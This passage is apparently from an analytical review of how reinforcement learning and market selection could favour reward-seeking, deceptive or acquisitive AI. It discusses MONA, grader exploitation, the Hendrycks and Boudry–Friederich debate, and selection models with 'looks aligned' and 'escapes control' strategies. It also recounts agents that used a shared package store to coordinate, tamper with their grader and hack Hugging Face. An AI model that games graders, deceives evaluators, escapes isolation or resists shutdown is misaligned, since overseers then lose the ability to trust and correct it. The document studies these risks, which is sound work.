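The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the chances of doing well on the rest of the task. Actual later rewards no longer affect the update for that action, so an agent gains nothing by following a long plan whose purpose the overseer cannot see.

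The agent may also miss good plans. In the 500-step server example, the agent would learn to spend ten steps setting up the server if the overseer understood its value and approved of those steps. Otherwise, the agent would produce about 18% less than it could have. The loss should be largest where outcome-based training would find strategies that people would never have thought of, which is also where developers have the most reason to use that training.

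*MONA* acknowledges that an agent can still cheat within a single step, for example by making an action look more useful than it is. Training on approval might also teach the agent to want approval, and if overseers like to see spare capacity, the training will reward the agent for acquiring it. The method also does not remove any ambition that came from pretraining. An agent that already had a distant goal could earn approval at every step while waiting for a chance to pursue that goal.

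### Whether a good character lasts

Suppose an honest character guides 99% of a model's attempts and a cheating one guides the rest, and that cheating raises the expected reward from 0.50 to 0.55. Under the natural policy gradient used earlier, with a step size of 1, the honest character loses its majority after about 92 steps. If better documents had raised its starting share to 99.9%, it would have kept its majority for about 138 steps. A good start therefore delays this loss when other behaviour earns more reward. When honesty and cheating earn the same reward, the honest character could last much longer, because only chance and side effects of other training would erode it.

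o3's growing tendency to side with its grader supports the same conclusion, although that run included no safety training. Anthropic trains Claude's character extensively, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about the grader increased during training. In a comment on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, one of the study's researchers guessed that reward-centred motives currently outweigh the differences in character training across all models.

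These motives might not belong to any character the model plays. A comment on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* quotes OpenAI's finding that a model took misaligned actions without adopting a misaligned persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to keep users engaged and learns to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The model as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters wanted it.

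They also point out that networks can learn to pursue goals from scratch, as those that mastered chess and Go did, so a large increase in reinforcement learning could make the character view less useful. In their experience, the view predicted behaviour as well in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, as it had before. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) finds that models trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers react less to instructions to adopt a persona than models trained on examples. This could mean that the training fixes one character more firmly, or that character matters less to how such models work.

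Continuing to reward good character during reinforcement learning can help, as Jagadeesh and colleagues found, but this reward has to outweigh the reward for cheating. If 5% of the tasks in the simple example rewarded honesty, the honest character would have to outscore the cheating one by more than 0.95 on those tasks for training to favor it. A model that could tell the tasks apart might be honest on those and cheat on the rest.

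Removing the reward for cheating is better, but this is difficult when another AI does the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that stronger AI graders greatly reduced exploitation but did not end it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a model that never learned to exploit a weak grader but did learn to exploit a more accurate one. Whether a model learns an exploit depends on how often it happens to try something that fools the grader. On hard problems, an attempt that fools the grader may be the only one in its group to pass, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly.

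When a business simulation rewards making money, a model that pursues money is doing the task, not exploiting a flaw that developers could fix. They would instead have to cap the reward or penalize harmful ways of making money. This might reduce performance, as Opus 4.8's better behavior may have reduced its profit.

Even if rewards stayed the same, making models stronger could change which characters score well when a model plays them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger imagines four such characters: an aligned and a misaligned AI like those in fiction, and an aligned and a misaligned AI based on the model's guess about how a real superintelligence would behave. A weak model plays a superintelligence badly, so training favours the fictional kind. As models improve, playing a superintelligence scores better. Hubinger thinks the misaligned superintelligence would be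 much harder to deal with than today's misaligned characters, which are easy to catch because they write out their bad reasoning.

His argument explains why both superintelligent characters would gain, but not why the misaligned one would beat the aligned one. If they scored equally well, their starting shares would matter a lot, and documents describing a trustworthy superintelligence might do more good than stories about ordinary helpful assistants. Hubinger wants developers to teach models what good character involves and then train the parts that are easiest to check, in the hope that the rest will follow. In an earlier experiment, researchers trained a model on some of the traits that documents had attributed to an undesirable character, and it acquired the others too.

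Developers can also look for unwanted motives inside a model. Marks and colleagues expect this to remain feasible because a model represents traits such as deceit in much the same way whether they belong to the assistant or to people in its training text. Researchers can therefore compare the assistant with many examples from that text, though they may have fewer for a character based on a guess about superintelligence. Researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Fable 5, and suppressing it changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A developer who tried to remove such a representation during training would therefore be working against the reward.

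## Selection among deployed models and their developers

Once a developer releases a model with fixed weights, rewards no longer change it, but people still determine how widely it is used and copied. Customers choose between it and its rivals, other companies imitate it, and its developer eventually builds on it or retires it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that this competition will favour selfish, power-seeking AI even if nobody sets out to build it.

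### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. AI agents will vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them to different jobs. New agents resemble earlier ones because developers reuse old weights, data and designs. Some agents spread further than others. Selection does not require exact copying. For example, people abandoned Internet Explorer as Chrome improved, and Microsoft then built Internet Explorer's replacement, Edge, on the technology behind Chrome.

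He then argues that competition will gradually weaken human control. If an AI writes good advertisements for a year without needing correction, checking its work starts to look like a waste of money. The company may stop giving it detailed instructions and ask it for a whole campaign, and later let it use bank accounts and hire and fire staff. Companies that refuse to delegate will lose to those that do. Hendrycks thinks developers already made a similar trade when they moved from programs like Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess program, whose rules engineers could inspect, to neural networks, which are more capable but much harder to understand.

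The traits that help an AI spread matter more when humans have less control. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. A business will find it harder to switch off an agent it relies on every day than one it can easily do without. An agent that gains resources and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it. Hendrycks argues that a few careful developers would not prevent this outcome, because less careful ones would outcompete them.

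Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the motive. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions need not understand why this leaves them with more offspring. His argument is therefore mainly about acquisitive behaviour, which may or may not come from ambition.

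### Dogs, aircraft and feral AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which a process can be more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how accurately individuals are copied, how smoothly fitness changes with small modifications, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals evolving in the wild are a typical case, while empires are a marginal one because, although some grow faster than others, they have no clear offspring.

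AI differs from the typical case in three main ways. Companies borrow ideas from one another, so lines of descent mix. Engineers can make large changes at once, whereas evolution mostly works by small ones. Engineers also have some idea of what a change will do, and people have a purpose in mind when they choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider this last difference the most important.

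The first two differences seem less reassuring. Borrowing can help a trait spread faster. Bacteria pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that AI could do something similar with code. Large changes don't rule out selection either. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) models AIs that design successors quite unlike themselves. Fitness need not rise in this model, but it approaches the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every AI has some minimum chance of leaving a copy that never changes.

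The purpose behind the selection matters more, as domesticated animals show. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing dogs that attacked people or preventing them from breeding. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced the opposite of selfishness. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection. Domesticated AI would not necessarily be safe. People have also bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for killing, though even an army would not want a weapon that attacked its owner.

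Boudry and Friederich think market competition can also work like domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of security failures exposed by the 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie. Nuclear power has also become safer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses than aircraft or reactors and engineers understand it less well. But they argue that many uses bring many kinds of testing, and that farmers bred plants and animals for centuries without understanding genes. Those farmers had accidents, such as potatoes that turned poisonous, but they still guided the selection.

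The comparison with airlines has a weakness, because a plane crash harms the airline's own customers, while the victims of an AI agent are often people other than its owner. In Vending-Bench, an agent that lied to suppliers or organized a cartel could make more money for the business it ran. A customer with such an agent has little reason to replace it unless the law or a bad reputation makes the conduct costly. Customers may therefore select for agents that are docile towards them but ruthless towards everyone else.

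An AI that understood how people were choosing among models could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that this assumes the AI is already selfish, which is what natural selection was supposed to explain. They add that the selfishness would have to grow over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good objection to Hendrycks's explanation, but a model could already have picked up ambition from human text or from rewards for acquisition. That ambition would then persist unless selection after release removed it.

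Boudry and Friederich concede that if AIs copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, selection could make them seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this going feral, the term for domesticated animals that escape and breed freely. Even then, they think intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They accept that breeder-like control makes a catastrophe less likely, according to Open Forum.

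Boudry and Friederich disagreed about AI risk before they wrote their article. In a later summary, Boudry says he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution producing selfish AI but still worries about other dangers.

### Cowen's request for a model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had not built a formal model, as economists and evolutionary biologists routinely do. Cowen wanted the model to reflect that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and he doubted that everyone wants a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include people's ability to use contracts that tie an AI's rewards to its work, and to stop investing in AIs that shirk.

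A very simple model that includes the first point has two versions of an agent, a cautious one and a bold one that takes resources and permissions without asking. The bold version gets more done, so its use grows by 10% relative to the cautious version's in each release cycle. If it starts with 1% of all use, it reaches half after about 48 cycles, the same as the number of generations in the example of a taste for status. That takes 12 years if a cycle lasts three months and 48 years if it lasts a year.

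Now let buyers penalize disobedience. In each cycle, the bold version disobeys 20% of its customers, and those who notice switch to the cautious one. If a share d of them notice, the ratio of bold to cautious use changes each cycle by a factor of roughly

1.1 × (1 − 0.2d)

The factor falls below 1 when d is above about 45%. If 30% of the affected customers notice, the bold version still spreads, though it now takes about 137 cycles to reach half of all use. If 60% notice, it declines. But if a third version were equally bold and hid half of what those customers would have noticed, only 30% would notice, so it would spread. Buyers can therefore select for obedience only to the extent that they can detect disobedience, as with penalties in training.

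In this model customers leave one at a time, but a scandal can affect every copy of a model at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) explains why this matters with an example in which the environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Only copies that did the rewarded thing reproduce. If every copy of an agent always pursues the task, they all reproduce in most generations, but the whole lineage dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule.

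Scandals could restrain the bold agent in the same way. Suppose it gains 10% on its rival in 19 cycles out of 20 but loses 90% of its relative use to a scandal in the other. Its average growth factor is 1.05, but one scandal wipes out about 24 cycles of growth, so the bold agent's relative use shrinks in the long run. A developer that judged it on a few good years of sales would miss the decline.

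### How accurately people must choose

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a much fuller model. In it, an aligned AI spends part of its resources on helping people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. Helping the human population as a whole does not help an AI compete, because its rivals benefit just as much from a larger or more capable population. It gains an advantage only if people reward the AIs that helped them.

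Suppose that people reward an aligned AI with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If helping costs a share c of an AI's normal growth and the reward adds a share B, selection favours full alignment when

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

If helping sets an AI back 20% and the reward gains it 30%, people must reward the right AIs at least 83% of the time for helping to be worthwhile. Cowen is right that people's preferences can make AI more pleasant, but the effect depends on how well people can tell which AIs have really helped them.

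Lo and Zhao also consider people who give no regular rewards but restore AIs after a shared failure, such as a hardware fault. Helping people then works like insurance. If failures happen in 10% of cycles, helping carries a 20% penalty and people choose correctly 98% of the time, the best strategy under the formula is to help in about 48% of cases. If the AIs can also restore themselves, with half the capacity that people provide, the figure drops to about 1%. Selection can therefore largely stop favouring helpfulness before AIs are fully independent.

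Punishment can backfire too. In another version of the model, people cut the growth of AIs they judge to be self-directed, but they judge wrongly 10% of the time. An AI can stay self-directed, or it can give up 10% of its growth to comply, 15% to look aligned, or 20% to copy itself outside human control. The table gives each type's growth as a share of what it would be without these losses or penalties.

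| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Looks aligned | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-direction does better when the penalty is smaller, and looking aligned does better when it is larger, because compliant AIs then lose too much when people misjudge them. If people judged wrongly only 5% of the time, compliance would do best even under the maximum penalty.

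Good behaviour can also fade when control ends. If helping people reduces an AI's reproduction by 5% per cycle and brings no targeted reward, the ratio of helpful to self-directed AIs falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles.

Harris reaches a related conclusion about AIs that design their successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If an AI's capability and its skill at deceiving evaluators both add to its fitness, and the two evolve independently, selection maximizes both. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on objective tasks, without human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tasks, but deceiving people would no longer help them. But docility is hard to measure without human judgement, so his remedy could weaken the domestication that Boudry and Friederich rely on.

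*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that most of its simulated alignment strategies ended in deceptive AIs that scored highly but had little true value. Better evaluators combined with tests that changed over time produced safer results. All these models, like the simple market one, rest on assumed costs and error rates, which researchers would have to measure before using the models to forecast. Lo and Zhao also define alignment by behaviour, so their results do not show what an AI wants.

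### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users trying to keep a model available. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, but restored it after users objected. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT about six months later, in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026).

Many users had become attached to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep it and found signs of a relationship with the model, such as companionship, in 402 (27%). *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the model to a friend and "cried all morning". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. Other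 users wanted to keep GPT-4o for practical reasons. They had learned its quirks and built their work around it, and one called losing it without notice a huge blow to business.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, though not its training data or methods. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run, adapt and copy the model, and OpenAI would no longer control its reproduction.

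Darwin distinguished deliberate breeding from unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without planning to change the breed. GPT-4o's users were doing something like unconscious selection. The episode can be explained without assuming that the model wanted to survive. Boudry and Friederich point out that cocker spaniels have floppy ears because people find them cute, and that describing the spaniels' genes as manipulating breeders adds nothing to this explanation.

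The case is weak evidence that users select for ambition. They valued GPT-4o's warmth and their familiarity with it after its 451 days as ChatGPT's default model, not a tendency to gather resources. People who post in a campaign may also differ from other users. Delaying a model's retirement helps it survive but doesn't reproduce it, so the trait would spread only if developers gave later models a similar manner. OpenAI has some reason to do this, since it acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. The episode also supports the domestication view in one respect, because OpenAI retired the model despite the protests.

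### Shared notes and self-funding agents

Behaviour can spread between agents that read each other's notes, even if their weights don't change. Suppose an agent leaves a note advising others to reserve spare servers early. If agents that follow the advice do better, and people or other agents copy the notes of successful agents more often, the advice will spread. Notes meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection if they vary, get copied, and differ in ways that affect how often they are copied. Developers could interrupt this process by checking or deleting notes before passing them on.

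In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face after finding a way to communicate with each other. Brennan and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents a cybersecurity task, each in an environment meant to be isolated. The agents discovered that they could all reach an internal store of software packages, and they used it as a message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also found refusals and cases of agents helping others without benefiting themselves.

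This shows that agents can pass material to one another on a large scale, but not that selection favoured acquisitive messages. Researchers could test that by tracing which messages other agents copied and checking whether those that encouraged agents to gain resources or access spread further than the rest.

An agent that paid for its own computing would depend less on people to keep it running. Suppose it costs $100 a month to run. If it earns $90, someone has to cover the difference and can decide to stop. If it earns $110 and spends the surplus on more copies that do equally well, their number grows by 10% a month and increases a thousandfold in about six years. Any habit that raises the agent's net income then leads to more copies. Money left over from one job also pays for later ones, whereas resources in a training episode lose their value when the reward arrives. These conditions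 would be much closer to the ones that favoured lasting ambition in humans.

None of the models that ran real businesses for Andon Labs made a profit, so they were well short of supporting themselves. A profitable agent would also need bank accounts and server contracts, which banks, hosting companies and courts could take away. People could control how such an agent spreads by requiring a responsible owner to approve each new copy.

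### Ambitious companies with obedient products

Competition also acts on AI companies. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but, as Boudry recalls, it later joined a fierce commercial race. In interviews recorded between 2016 and 2019, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned that if people did not program AI systems correctly, natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first.

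Acquisitive AI can spread even if no model has ambitions of its own. A company might sell agents that follow their owners' instructions to buy up scarce supplies, collect customers' data and win contracts from rivals. If companies that use such agents grow faster, others will buy or copy the agents. The ambition comes from the owners, managers and investors, and the agents may simply be obedient. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness would still cover some of this behavior, because in his view an AI that takes over a person's job often behaves selfishly, even if it doesn't intend to.

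Boudry argues that ruthless competition between companies need not produce ruthless products, because customers decide which products succeed. This argument is convincing when a family chooses a household assistant, but less so when a trading firm chooses an agent to outwit other traders. Cowen himself raised this possibility when he asked whether finance bots would be the ones to end the world.

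Changing an agent's instructions can help show whether ambition comes from the company or the model. If a company tells its agents to stop expanding and they stop, the ambition was probably the company's. If they keep acquiring resources or look for ways around the order, the cause is more likely to be a motive or habit in the model. Retraining might correct that, but it would do little about a company's ambition, which calls for measures aimed at companies, such as competition law and liability for harm.

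Rules that apply to every company can also remove the penalty for being careful. Suppose a safety feature slows an agent down, so that rivals without it grow 10% faster in each release cycle. If only one company adopts the feature, and it starts with half the market, its share falls to 1% after about 48 cycles. If every company has to adopt it, none falls behind because of it. Companies in countries without the rule would still have an advantage, which is one reason Hendrycks worries as much about national competition as about commercial competition.

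A company's ambition can still shape its models, because the company chooses the tasks and scores for the next round of training. If it rewarded new agents according to the profits they made, without any limit, its wish for growth would become a selection pressure on the model.
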